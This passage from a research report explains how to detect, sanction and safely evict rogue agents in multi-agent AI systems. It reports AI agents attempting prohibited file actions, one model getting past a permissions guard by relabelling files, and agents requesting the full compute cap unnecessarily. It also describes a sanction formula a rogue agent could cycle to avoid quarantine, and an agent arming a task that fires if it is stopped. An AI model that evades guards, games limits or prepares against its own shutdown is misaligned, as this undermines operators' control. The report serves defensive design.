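|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None possible | 46 | 332 |
| Detailed written rule, no guard | None possible | 0 | 365 |
| Guard that checks the file's current permissions | 32 | 22 | 358 |
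| Guard that checks the file's original permissions | 51 | 0 | 367 |

The guard that checked the original permissions stopped every prohibited action the models proposed. In 44 of the 51 episodes where it blocked an action, the model then finished the task safely, and in the other seven it did not finish. Blocking individual actions therefore sacrificed much less useful work than ending every suspicious episode would have.

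The guard blocked violations but did not deter the models from attempting them. With no rule, they committed a violation in 46 episodes. With the guard, they attempted one in 51, even though their instructions described it. They had little reason to hold back, because the instructions also said they could choose another action after a denial.

The detailed written rule was better at preventing violations. It explained that summarising or relabelling a file does not lift the restriction on it, and the models made no prohibited attempts. This suggests that clear information can prevent violations by agents willing to comply, but it doesn't show that a written rule would stop a malicious agent.

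The weaker guard failed because an agent could change what the guard checked. In one kind of scenario, relabelling the file made its current permissions look less strict, although the original restriction still applied. All 22 violations under this guard happened in those scenarios, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, committed 18 of them. The guard blocked an attempt in 32 episodes, and in eight of those the agent later committed a violation anyway.

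Abdullah X's tasks were artificial, and only one language model made decisions in each episode, so the experiment did not test a whole society. Even for these tasks, zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1 per cent.

In a separate experiment, four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power, and the system capped every request at 30. When Abdullah X told the agents about the cap, some that needed less asked for exactly 30. Among agents instructed to maximise the benefit to everyone, the number of such requests rose from 2 to 16 out of 256. An instruction to ask only for what the task needed reduced the number to zero. Agents may therefore need a reminder that a published rate limit is only a maximum.

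### When to move up the ladder

A ladder needs a rule for deciding when an agent moves up. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose five levels: 0 allows an operation, 1 sends an alert, 2 flags the operation, 3 redirects it and 4 quarantines the agent. Quarantine removes the agent from the message system, cancels its credentials for using tools and blocks its network traffic. The level is

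L = min(4, base + ⌊H/k⌋),

where base is the starting level for that kind of violation, H is the number of violations by the agent within a recent time window, and k is the number of violations that raises the level by one. The brackets mean rounding down. If k is 2 and a violation starts at level 1, the second violation in the window brings level 2, the fourth brings level 3 and the sixth brings quarantine.

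A circuit breaker handles sudden bursts of violations. If an agent commits more than 3k violations within a quarter of the window, the system quarantines it immediately, and only a human operator can lift the quarantine. For violations that start at level 1 or above, the ordinary formula already quarantines the agent at 3k violations, so the breaker's main effect is to require human review before the agent is released.

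Pathak and Jain claim that the level always settles at a fixed value within a limited time if an agent commits at most one violation per processing cycle, but their proof sketch does not establish this. It shows that the level never exceeds 4 and rises with the number of violations in the window. However, that number falls again as old violations expire. With k at 2, an agent that commits two violations, waits for them to expire and repeats this can alternate between levels 1 and 2 forever. A rogue agent could use this to stay out of quarantine.

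The other support comes from simulation, where the level settled in 97.37 per cent of 10,000 runs, and in 99.91 per cent with the circuit breaker. Pathak and Jain attribute the failures without the circuit breaker to agents that committed more than 0.4 violations per cycle. They consider this a breach of the theorem's assumption, but the assumption as stated allows one violation per cycle.

Pathak and Jain also tested the whole system on five agents that processed online orders. It stopped 98.3 per cent of the violations they injected, but these followed known patterns, and no adversary tried to adapt to the rules. The ladder of sanctions also protected legitimate operations. When Pathak and Jain replaced its levels with a choice between allowing and denying, the share of legitimate operations on which the system wrongly acted rose from 1.1 to 8.9 per cent. Without milder responses, the system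 had to deny operations that its classifier rated almost equally likely to be harmless or harmful.

### Does the threat of expulsion work?

The best evidence on expulsion comes from experiments with people. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, studied 128 students at Brown University in groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 10 experimental dollars and chose how many to put into a common account. Each dollar in the account paid 20 cents to every member, so contributing a dollar cost the giver 80 cents but brought the group $3.20. Each player earned $32 per round if everybody contributed everything and $10 if nobody contributed.

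Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67 per cent of the players' money in the first round to 31 per cent in the third and 8 per cent in the last. In the expulsion games, players could see what each member contributed and vote to remove members after every round except the last. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player moved to a second group with only $5 per round, and everyone who voted to expel them paid 25 cents.

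When the 64 students who had first played without expulsion played with it, they began by contributing 83 per cent and reached almost 98 per cent by the twelfth round. The other 64 played with expulsion twice. In their second game they started at about 95 per cent, and every remaining member contributed everything in rounds 10 to 13.

Contributions were higher from the first round, before anybody had been expelled, so the threat of expulsion itself had an effect. Groups still expelled an average of 4.5 of their 16 members in the game that followed the one without expulsion, 2.25 in the first game of the other sessions and 1.25 in their second. Every expelled player was either the lowest contributor or the next lowest, expelled together with the lowest.

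Most of the expelled players had contributed something in the round when they were voted out, just over $6 on average. If they had stayed and kept contributing, each remaining member would have earned about $1.20 more per round. The groups gave up that income to make the threat of expulsion believable.

Software agents might not do the same. Voting to expel someone cost money, so nobody would have done it if all the players had cared only about their own earnings and known this about one another. The threat worked because some people will pay to punish a free rider, or because others believe they will. Agents built to maximise their own payoff may lack this willingness, so a designer would have to supply it, for example by building in punishers, as Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest.

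The effect also depended on the players still facing a possible sanction. In the working-paper version, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) reported that contributions fell exceptionally sharply in the last round, when the group could no longer expel anybody. A follow-up experiment, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, allowed expulsion only after the fifth of 15 rounds. Adding a vote on punishment after the tenth round raised contributions before it.

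In Brafman and Tennenholtz's game, an agent that cheats an obedient partner once and is then evicted earns 10, while obeying earns 2 per meeting. Immediate eviction therefore deters an agent only if it expects more than five meetings, including the current one. A software agent created for a single task may not have that many.

Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues point out in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions* that exclusion can also be ineffective against agents that refuse to take part, because being excluded looks the same as not participating. In their simulation at Imperial College London, 90 agents had to fight their way through 60 levels, sharing out weapons, shields and potions after each victory. Some agents took equipment but avoided fighting, and the group could punish them only by denying them a share for a number of levels. This also weakened the group,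 because an agent without equipment was less useful in the next fight.

When sanctions had a fixed length, groups got furthest with exclusions of about four levels. Without sanctions, free riders wasted equipment, while exclusions of seven levels or more left too many agents unarmed. Blackledge and colleagues then tried graduated sanctions, which grew by one level with each repeated violation. Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources, had identified graduated sanctions as a feature of durable institutions.

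Setting the maximum exclusion too long did not hurt groups with graduated sanctions, because agents could collect equipment between exclusions. But at a length of four, all the methods worked about equally well, so graduated sanctions are most useful when the designers don't know the best length in advance, as is usual in a new society. Blackledge and colleagues explain their results mainly by which agents held equipment, and say only that agents may also have had more incentive to take part. Their simulation is so better evidence that graduated sanctions limit the harm done by exclusion than that they deter free riders.

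Ostrom's sanctions also depend on shared rules. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* argues that the power to punish is an institution in her sense only if shared rules guide its use. The students at Brown had no written rule about whom to expel, and a few of them voted against high contributors. No high contributor was expelled, because expulsion required half the group to agree.

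## How can removing a rogue agent break the system, and how is that prevented?

When groups in the Brown University game expelled a player, they lost only that player's future contributions. Removing a software agent can do more damage than its violation did, because the agent may hold a lock that others are waiting for or be the only member that can reach a supplier.

### The eviction constraint

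Let F be the collection of all sets of agents that the coordinator may have to remove, and let T be the longest interruption the society can accept. The society meets the eviction constraint if, for every set R in F and every moment t at which the removal of R may begin,

- every safety property holds before, during and after the removal, and
- every liveness property holds again for the remaining agents by time t + T.

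This formulation is a synthesis of the two kinds of guarantee that Shoham and Tennenholtz proved for lawful robots and what engineers commonly require of systems whose parts crash.

The constraint covers sets of agents because two agents may be each other's only standby, so the society can lose either but not both. It covers every moment because a payment agent may be easy to remove when idle but hard to remove halfway through a transfer. Liveness may lapse while one agent hands a job to another, but without a stated T, nobody could tell a slow recovery from a failed one. F can't contain every set because no society survives the loss of all its members. How large the sets can be depends on the design.

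An eviction also differs from a crash because an agent that expects removal can prepare for it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes how this could happen in a test environment for AI agents. A program waits for a regular signal from the agent and starts a task when the signal stops, so the operator has to disable the task before stopping the agent.

### A dead robot on a crossing

Switching off a robot parked on a crossing in the traffic grid doesn't free the robots queuing behind it, so termination alone fails the liveness half of the constraint. A robot that breaks down there does the same damage as one that parks there on purpose, so Southey used the parked robot as the worst case of a breakdown.

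The damage depends on where the robot loses power. Inside a block, lawful robots can choose among several shortest paths, so most could go around it. Only a robot whose destination was that exact point would wait forever.

A coordinator that can still steer the robot should therefore drive it off the grid before switching it off. If the robot no longer responds, somebody has to tow it without causing the collisions that the law prevents. One way is to halt all traffic. If all lawful robots stop and pause their internal clocks on the same tick, then restart together on a later one, the halt doesn't disturb the timing that the proof of no collisions relies on. No point on a 48 by 48 grid is more than 24 steps from an edge, so a tow truck that moves one point per tick could reach the robot and tow it off the grid in about 50 ticks. This society could promise a T of roughly 50 ticks, plus the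 time for detours around standing robots and for the queue to clear.

A software agent has no physical body to clear away, but it still leaves things behind when it is removed. For example, a purchasing society might have five agents: a planner that decides what to order, a buyer that places the orders, a payer that releases the money, a storekeeper that maintains the stock records and a courier that books deliveries. Suppose a sentinel has found that the buyer steers orders to a favoured supplier, and the coordinator is preparing to evict the buyer.

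### Filling the empty role

Once the buyer is gone, the planner's requests go unanswered. The remedy is a standby, or a way to create a replacement quickly.

*The Adaptive Agent Architecture*, by Kumar and Cohen, describes a way to protect a system against the loss of brokers, the agents that match requests with the agents able to carry them out. The brokers work as a team, and when an agent registers with one of them, that broker passes the agent's name and address to the others. If the team falls below a minimum size, the remaining brokers start new ones, possibly on other machines.

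The worked example has three brokers, a client, and one agent that can answer the client's requests. The agent is connected to the third broker. When that broker is killed, the other two detect the lost connection and both try to contact the agent. It accepts whichever broker reaches it first and refuses the other. The successful broker tells the other one, and the client's requests get through again. The system keeps working as long as one broker survives.

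The design assumes that a lost broker has stopped running and that the others are honest. An evicted broker may still be running, and agents connected to it would have no reason to look for another, so the coordinator has to tell them to disconnect. A rogue broker could also have registered false addresses with the whole team before its removal.

A second copy of the buyer would replace it quickly, but the copy would have the same bias towards one supplier if that bias came from the buyer's code or instructions. A standby agent from another developer costs more but is less likely to share the fault.

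### Restarting a faulty process

If an agent is faulty but not hostile, replacing it with a fresh copy may be enough. Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, makes such replacement routine. Its standard design is a supervision tree, in which workers do the computation and supervisors watch them. Supervisors can also have their own supervisors, which forms the tree.

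In Erlang/OTP, a supervisor starts its child processes in a listed order and terminates them in the reverse order, as *OTP Design Principles* explains. If each process depends only on those started before it, no process loses something it needs while it is still running. A coordinator that evicts several agents can follow the same rule and remove each agent before the ones it depends on.

The designer also chooses how much to restart. If four processes A, B, C and D start in that order and B fails, the supervisor can restart B alone. If C and D rely on B, it can restart them too, so that they don't stay connected to a process that no longer exists.

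Restarting doesn't cure a permanent fault, so supervisors limit restarts. In an example from soushi888's online notes *Supervision Tree*, a supervisor allows three restarts in five seconds. If a fourth is needed in that time, the supervisor stops its remaining children and then fails too. The supervisor above it handles the failure, usually by restarting the whole branch. A repeated failure moves up the tree until a restart includes the part causing it or the application stops.

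Restarting an agent works well when the fault is bad temporary state, such as a corrupted variable, because the new process starts clean. A restarted rogue runs the same program, so restarting is a poor remedy for malice. A rogue that crashed on purpose four times in five seconds would also bring down the other agents under its supervisor. A society that uses supervision trees should therefore put agents it doesn't trust under separate supervisors, and replace a malicious agent instead of restarting it.

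### Unfinished work and locked resources

The buyer has reserved goods that nobody has paid for, and it holds the lock on the supplier account. A lock lets only one agent use a resource at a time, which prevents two agents from placing the same order. If the agent holding the lock disappears without releasing it, no one can order anything.

In *Using Domain-Independent Exception Handling Services to Enable Robust Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2003), Klein, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Dellarocas simulated agent deaths in the contract net, a protocol in which agents put tasks out to bid. An exception-handling service performed substantially better than existing methods. This supports having a common service reassign unfinished work, although the evidence comes from simulated deaths in one protocol. A coordinator that plans an eviction should have an easier task, because it knows which agent is about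 to leave and can list its jobs beforehand.

For each job, the coordinator can choose between handover and compensation. Handover gives the job to another agent, along with whatever that agent needs to continue it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says that removing an agent from a company should include securely transferring or retiring any resources the agent owned. Compensation is a new action that offsets a completed one, such as cancelling the reservation or refunding a customer. It doesn't fully reverse the original action. The supplier may charge a fee, and another customer may already have gone elsewhere because the goods seemed to be sold.

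The usual remedy for abandoned locks is a lease, a lock that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. Without an expiry, a crashed client could hold a lock forever (Kleppmann, 2016). The length of the lease affects T. With a 30-second lease, and no other way to cancel the lock, the new buyer may have to wait until 30 seconds after the old buyer last renewed it. A shorter lease reduces the wait but makes an honest agent more likely to lose its lock during a brief delay.

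Leases also create a risk, because one can expire while its holder is still acting on it. Suppose the old buyer checks that it holds the lock, then freezes while its computer clears unused memory. The lease expires, and the new buyer takes the lock. The old buyer then resumes without detecting the pause and sends its order. Both agents have now used the account, and they may have ordered the same goods. According to Kleppmann, HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug. Better timing can't fully prevent it, because leases depend on the clocks of several machines and, according to etcd, many things can make a lease expire falsely.

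### Rejecting orders from an agent that has gone

The remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time a client acquires the lock. The client attaches it to every request, and the resource rejects any request whose number is lower than the highest it has received. In an example from Hazelcast, a company that makes data-storage software, the first client gets token 1 and pauses. A second client gets token 2 and uses the resource. When the first client resumes and sends a request with token 1, the resource rejects it.

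The supplier account will accept token 1 until it receives token 2, so an evicted buyer could still place an order after the lock has passed to its successor but before the successor has contacted the account. Before activating the new buyer, a coordinator can close this gap by setting the account to refuse any token below 2. The account has to do the checking because a rogue agent can't be trusted to stop when its lease runs out.

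A single account is easy to protect in this way, but an agent may have started work in many places. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found actions that took effect after the software had reported a run as cancelled or timed out. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs of success aren't enough. The table adapts its comparison.

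| What the coordinator observes | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancellation | The service accepted or attempted the request | Delegated or prepared work takes effect |
| The agent's process exits | One program has stopped | Queued messages, timers and remote tasks continue |
| The issuer revokes the agent's token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other credentials derived from it, or work already accepted, remain valid |
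| One service reports no open work | That service is clear | A message is on its way from another service |

All four could be true of the old buyer, and its reservation could still become a purchase. The buyer might have queued a message before its removal, and a remote worker could read it an hour later and confirm the order.

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, an agent's powers derive from an original grant called the authorisation root. Each root has a numbered period, called an epoch. To shut down an agent's authority, a central ledger retires the current epoch so that nobody can issue new powers under it. Every service that could carry out an order then installs a fence, which blocks any operation that depends on the retired epoch. Each service also lists the operations it accepted before installing its fence, because any accepted after the epoch was retired but before the fence was installed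 may already be complete.

Finally, the coordinator compares the services' records of messages sent and received to check that nothing is still in transit. Separate reports of empty inboxes and outboxes aren't enough, even if they are truthful, because a service can send a message just after reporting an empty outbox, and the recipient can report an empty inbox just before that message arrives.

The result can be "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". "Quiescent" means that the old authority can no longer cause a protected effect. A timeout counts as indeterminate, never as success. In the tests, two runs that only sent a cancellation and one that only retired the epoch still accepted an order scheduled earlier. Two runs with fences, one with a restart and one with an outdated process rejected it. These few runs involved no outside service, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't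 measure how well it would work in practice. The guarantee covers only services registered with the protocol, and a service that offers no way to query, fence or time out its operations can't provide evidence of success.

### Sparing innocent helpers

The buyer may have passed some of its authority to other agents. The coordinator could revoke the buyer's authority in a cascade, as in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), where revoking a lead agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it.

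A cascade can evict agents that did nothing wrong. Suppose both the buyer and the storekeeper have authorised the same price-checking agent. A cascade from the buyer would remove the price checker, and the storekeeper would lose a helper it was entitled to use. *VERA* (2026) gives a more exact rule. If G is the graph of delegations and e is the one being withdrawn, the agents that should lose their authority are

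reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

which means every agent that had a chain of authorisation before the withdrawal and has none after it. To evict the buyer, the coordinator withdraws every delegation to or from it. The price checker still has a chain through the storekeeper, so it stays.

If the price checker used the storekeeper's permission to justify continuing the buyer's last request, the evicted agent's authority would remain in effect under another name. Zhu and Wang therefore allow work to continue only if the system explicitly reattaches it to a current authorisation that is sufficient by itself.

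### Keys and communication links

Some societies divide a secret among their members so that no single agent can use it. Suppose any two of the planner, the payer and the buyer can together recover the key that signs large payments. In the standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each agent knows one point on the line. If the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 2x, the planner could hold the point (1, 9), the payer (2, 11) and the buyer (3, 13). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. Real systems use arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

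Evicting the buyer leaves two shares, and both are needed to recover the key, so the key would be lost if one more agent failed. The buyer also still knows its own share and needs only one accomplice to sign a payment.

Resharing solves both problems by moving the points to a new line with the same key. The planner picks a random line through zero, say y = 3x, and the payer picks another, say y = 2x. Each sends the other its line's value at the other's x, then adds the value it receives and its own line's value at its own x to its share. The planner's share becomes 9 + 3 + 2 = 14 and the payer's becomes 11 + 6 + 4 = 21, which lie on y = 7 + 7x. They can also jointly compute a share of 35, at x = 4, for the new buyer. If the old buyer combines its 13 with the planner's 14, it gets 14.5 instead of the key, 7.

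The remaining agents have to delete their old shares, because the planner's old share, 9, can still be combined with the buyer's share, 13, to recover the key. If the buyer may already have recovered the key, the society needs a new one, since resharing doesn't change the key.

Removing an agent can also disconnect others from the network. If the courier can reach the others only through the buyer, removing the buyer cuts the courier off. Before removing the buyer, a coordinator can test for this by deleting it from a map of the links and checking whether the remaining agents can still reach one another.

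Designers can also provide spare links in advance. To stay connected after the loss of any f agents, each agent needs links to at least f + 1 others, so a society of n agents needs at least n(f + 1)/2 links. Well-chosen layouts come very close to this minimum. Twenty agents that must stay connected after losing any two need 30 links, whereas linking every pair would take 190. The links also have to be in the right places. If a single agent joins two tightly linked groups, removing it cuts them off from each other, however many links each group has.

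### The false data that remains

Before it was evicted, the buyer gave its favoured supplier high ratings in the society's shared memory. The storekeeper's weekly summary repeated them, the planner used the summary to draw up the next month's orders, and the courier booked deliveries to match. Removing the buyer corrects none of this. *AI Debris* (2026) argues more generally that withdrawing an AI system doesn't remove its influence on later decisions.

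The obvious repair is a rollback, which restores the data to an earlier state. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists what a rollback should cover, including the original memory, summaries, search indexes, saved plans, permissions and files shared with other agents. Before rolling back, the agents should quarantine the suspect data and record its lineage, meaning what was derived from what. If they delete the buyer's ratings first, they may lose the only evidence connecting those ratings to the planner's orders.

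Restoring a complete old copy is simple but wasteful. If one in twenty entries since the last clean copy came from the buyer, the society would discard nineteen other entries for every one of the buyer's. A scoped rollback removes only the buyer's entries and whatever depends on them. It keeps more honest work, but its accuracy depends on records of which entries came from which. Language models make those records incomplete, because an agent that has read a false rating can later repeat it in its own words without naming the source. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider rollback much harder when it involves shared memory and the network's layout than when it involves a single agent (*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*).

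Some effects can't be rolled back. The society can delete a false rating, but it can't recall an email that a supplier has already read. Lu makes the same point about test environments, where shutdown can't necessarily undo what an agent has already done to another organisation's system. The society can only compensate for such effects, which is one reason to quarantine a suspect early, while its influence is still small.

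### Agreeing on who is still a member

Suppose the planner and the courier have registered the buyer's removal, but the payer and the storekeeper haven't. The planner reassigns an order, the old buyer places it anyway, and the payer releases the money because it still treats the buyer as a member. The society pays for the order twice, even though every honest agent followed the rules.

To prevent this, the members need to apply membership changes in the same order. They can number each version of the member list and put that number on every message. If list 8 includes the old buyer and list 9 doesn't, an agent that has adopted list 9 refuses instructions sent under list 8. Agents still using list 8 can make mistakes, so important resources, such as the payment account, should check the number too.

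The members also have to prevent two different versions of list 9. A common solution is to require approval from a majority of the members on list 8. Any two majorities of five agents share at least one agent, so two versions can't both pass if each agent approves only one. If the network splits three against two, the group of three can continue, but the group of two can't change the list until the connection returns. This gives up some liveness to protect safety. If agents might lie about their votes, the system needs a stronger protocol and larger majorities.

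Once the members have decided, everyone has to hear about it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for this, published in October 2026 as version 0.1, a draft for discussion. Agents send short messages about their state to a status server, which passes changes on to dashboards, coordinators and any other authorised observer. The messages contain no prompts or answers, so the server doesn't become a second store of private conversations.

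ASP keeps an agent's condition separate from its standing. Each agent announces how often it will send a heartbeat, a message that proves it is still running. If the server receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable and the agent's last known task as stale, so others know that the information may be out of date. An agent that promised a heartbeat every 10 seconds becomes unreachable after 25 seconds of silence. This doesn't mean that the agent is dead or guilty, and a new message from it restores its status.

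Quarantine belongs to a different category, called governance. A sentinel that suspects the buyer sets it to "under review". The coordinator compares the sentinel's suspicion with other evidence, then quarantines the buyer, restricts its permissions or returns it to normal. The buyer can't clear its own status, and a sentinel can't overrule a decision made with an operator's authority. While the buyer is in quarantine, other components can stop sending it work, and the operator can revoke the credential it uses to report to the server.

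Sentinels send heartbeats too. If one becomes unreachable, the agents it watched are unmonitored, and Gosmar and colleagues recommend that the coordinator consider restricting those agents until monitoring resumes.

ASP would make a decision visible to everyone at about the same time, but other components have to enforce it. For example, revoking the buyer's reporting credential doesn't stop the buyer from placing orders. Version 0.1 also has no status for permanent eviction, and it lets a server discard an agent's live state after a period of silence (24 hours is recommended). A society that uses ASP should therefore store its numbered membership lists elsewhere. Gosmar and colleagues haven't yet tested how quickly an alert leads to a quarantine that every observer can see.

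People and companies outside the society may not receive any of these messages. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that, at common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to an outsider who deals with the agent in good faith and doesn't know its authority has been revoked. The paper applies to AI agents a rule from the 1879 English case Drew v Nunn, in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority but a trader didn't know about the insanity. If the old buyer places another order with a supplier that nobody has warned, the owner of the society may have to pay for it.

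### A safe eviction, step by step

The remedies can conflict. If an agent's service has to continue, Lu requires a trusted replacement to take over before the agent stops, but two buyers with authority over the same account could place the same order. The coordinator can avoid both interrupted service and duplicate orders by preparing the new buyer without giving it authority, revoking the old buyer's authority, and only then activating the new one. The old buyer's process may still be running at that point, but it can no longer use the account.

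The following procedure combines these remedies. If the agent is causing serious harm, the coordinator should cut off its authority immediately and accept a longer interruption while completing the remaining steps.

1. **Quarantine the agent.** Stop giving it new work, restrict its access and tell the other members that it is under review. If it controls a machine, bring the machine to a safe place while it still responds.
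2. **List what depends on it.** Include its roles, locks, unfinished jobs, helpers, key shares, communication links and data. Look for tasks set to start when the agent falls silent, and disable them.
3. **Prepare the replacements.** Start the standby and open the spare links, but give the standby no authority yet.
4. **Agree on the new membership list.** Get the required majority of the current members to approve it, and give it the next number.
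5. **Cut off the old authority.** Revoke the agent's credentials, including those derived from them, and have every resource refuse its old tokens. Keep helpers that have valid authority from somebody else.
6. **Hand over the work.** Activate the replacement with a new token, give it the locks and the jobs worth continuing, and cancel or compensate for the others.
7. **Stop the process.** Terminate it if the society controls the machine it runs on, and remove any physical obstacle. If an outsider runs the agent, the society has to rely on the cut in step 5.
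8. **Reshare the secrets.** Make sure the remaining members delete their old shares, and replace any key that the agent may have recovered.
9. **Repair the data.** Trace what came from the agent, preserve the evidence, and correct or remove whatever depended on it.
10. **Notify outsiders.** Tell suppliers, customers and other societies that the agent no longer acts for this one. Do this as soon as step 5 is complete if the agent could still make deals with them.
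11. **Check the result.** Have an independent verifier look for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, and test whether the society is doing its work again. Treat anything the verifier can't determine as unfinished.

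## How many agents can a system lose and keep its guarantees?

Under the eviction constraint, a designer must specify in advance which sets of agents the society should be able to lose. How large those sets can be depends on what the agents do for one another and on how the society loses them, because a rogue agent that stays can do harm that an absent one cannot.

### Whose obedience matters

*Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) defines how much disobedience a set of rules can withstand. It models a society as a set of states, with an arrow for each move an agent can make from one state to another. The rules forbid some arrows but must leave at least one lawful arrow out of every state. The rules also have an objective, such as every agent finishing its task, and are effective if the objective holds once the forbidden arrows are removed. If only some agents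 obey, only their forbidden arrows are removed.

A group of agents is sufficient if the objective holds whenever the whole group obeys, whatever the other agents do. It is necessary if the objective fails whenever any member of the group disobeys. The resilience of the rules is the largest number k such that any k agents can disobey without defeating the objective.

The example is a computer room with one printer, two scanners and three PCs, which four agents use in turns. Agent a needs the printer and a PC at the same time, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. An agent holding everything it needs must release all of it on its next turn. The objective is for every agent to get everything it needs again and again.

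If a ignores the rule, it can keep the printer forever and b will never print. Agent b could do the same to a, so the obedience of both is necessary. The objective can still be met if only one of c and d disobeys, because that ties up only one scanner, but if both disobey they can keep both scanners from b. The groups {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are therefore sufficient. The resilience is still 0, because either a or b can defeat the objective by disobeying alone.

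Suppose that agent a leaves. Any two of the remaining three agents are sufficient, so the resilience rises to 1. The society can function without a, but not if a stays and disobeys. Ågotnes and colleagues assume that a takes nothing with it when it leaves. A coordinator therefore has to recover the printer before evicting a, or the eviction will make a's violation permanent.

An objective can also survive an agent's disobedience but fail in its absence. Suppose the rules of the purchasing society tell the courier to log every booking, and it never does. Every order still arrives, so the objective of delivering all orders is met. If the coordinator evicts the courier and no other agent can book deliveries, the objective fails. Neither result implies the other, so a designer has to test disobedience and absence separately.

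Spare resources raise the resilience. If each of the four agents needs only a PC, any two of them can hoard one each while the third PC keeps circulating, so the resilience is 2. This figure relies on some regimentation, since no agent in the example can take two devices of the same kind or a device it has no use for. Without that restriction, one agent could take all three PCs.

A single number can also hide which agents matter. A plant might be safe from overheating as long as it has at least one working sensor and either a working relief valve or a working automatic shutdown. It may then be able to lose five valves safely, but not its only sensor. For such cases, Ågotnes and colleagues replace the number with a logical condition that the group of obedient agents must meet.

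Checking whether a group's obedience is enough to guarantee an objective is fairly easy when the objective has to hold however events unfold, as the safety and liveness properties in this subject do. Extra obedience can't break such an objective because it only removes possible transitions, so the designer only has to test the case in which nobody outside the group obeys. Showing that any 3 of 20 agents can disobey without breaking the objective takes 1,140 tests, one for each set of three. Checking is harder when the designer wants something to remain possible, because an additional obedient agent may remove the only path to it. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the check is then co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

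### Reaching agreement when some members lie

Members of a society often have to decide something together, such as whether to pay for an order. Suppose that n members vote, that q votes make a quorum, and that up to f members are malicious. A malicious member may stay silent, or it may tell different members different things. Mazières (2019), in *Safety vs. Liveness in the Stellar Network*, gives two limits for this situation:

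- The members never reach contradictory decisions if at most 2q − n − 1 of them are malicious.
- They can still reach decisions if at most n − q of them are silent.

The first limit comes from the overlap between quorums. Any two quorums of q members out of n share at least 2q − n members. If all the shared members are malicious, they can vote "pay" with one quorum and "don't pay" with the other, and both decisions will count. The overlap therefore has to contain at least one honest member, who votes only once. The second limit holds because a silent member may never reply, so the members who still answer have to make up a quorum by themselves.

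A larger quorum raises the first limit and lowers the second. To withstand f malicious members whichever way they misbehave, the society needs q ≤ n − f and 2q − n ≥ f + 1. With the largest quorum that the first condition allows, q = n − f, the second becomes n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or

n ≥ 3f + 1.

A society of ten can withstand three malicious members with a quorum of seven, because any two quorums share at least four members, at least one of which is not malicious. The table shows what happens when the coordinator evicts three members.

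| Situation | Members | Malicious members left | Quorum | Liars that agreement can withstand | Silent members that progress can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any eviction | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Three guilty members evicted | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Three honest members evicted | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Three guilty members evicted, old quorum kept | 7 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Three honest members evicted, old quorum kept | 7 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

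Evicting the three malicious members leaves a society of seven that can withstand two new faults. If three honest members are evicted instead, four honest members remain with three malicious ones. The malicious members can vote "pay" with two of the honest members and "don't pay" with the other two, giving each decision the five votes it needs. They can also block any decision by staying silent, because the four honest votes are one too few. A quorum of six would prevent contradictory decisions but leave the honest members two votes short when the malicious ones stay silent. A quorum of four would let the honest members decide without them but make contradictory decisions easier. No quorum size restores the guarantee, because a society needs at least ten members to tolerate three malicious ones.

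A society of ten with three malicious members is at its limit, so evicting one honest member would break its guarantees. The society's margin is n − 3m − 1, where n is the number of members and m is the number who are actually malicious. Evicting a malicious member raises the margin by 2, and evicting an honest one lowers it by 1, so a series of evictions preserves the margin only if at least a third of the evicted members are malicious. If attacks were rare, the message detectors that Gosmar and Dahl tested would fall far short of that ratio, and a coordinator that evicted members on a single alarm could soon use up any margin.

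In the last two rows of the table, the coordinator removes three members but forgets to lower the quorum, so every decision needs the vote of every remaining member. If the removed members were malicious, one honest member's crash stops all decisions. If they were honest, any of the three malicious members still in the system can stop all decisions by not voting. Malicious members can do much less damage by lying, because two contradictory decisions would each need the vote of every honest member.

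The members can't fix this by voting either, because in a closed system, as Mazières points out, adding or removing members requires the same voting procedure that has just stopped working. The members should therefore approve the new quorum size together with the new membership list, while they can still reach the old quorum.

### Members who choose whom to trust

The arithmetic above assumes that all members are treated alike and that everyone uses the same list. Stellar, a public payment network, drops both assumptions. In the protocol Mazières describes in *The Stellar Consensus Protocol*, each member chooses its own quorum slices, which are sets of members whose agreement is enough to convince it. A quorum is a set of members that contains at least one complete slice for each member in it.

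In such a network it matters which members fail as well as how many. Mazières calls a set of members dispensable if the others can keep both agreement and progress whatever the members of that set do. To test a set, the designer deletes its members from the network and from everybody's slices. The set is dispensable if it passes two checks:

- After the deletion, any two quorums still have a member in common.
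- The members outside the set form a quorum by themselves, without any help from inside it. (The set of all members also counts as dispensable, as a special case for total failure.)

One of the paper's examples has ten members in three tiers. Each of the four top members, v1 to v4, needs agreement from three of the four, including itself. Each of the four middle members, v5 to v8, needs agreement from itself and any two top members. Each of the two lowest members, v9 and v10, needs agreement from itself and any two middle members.

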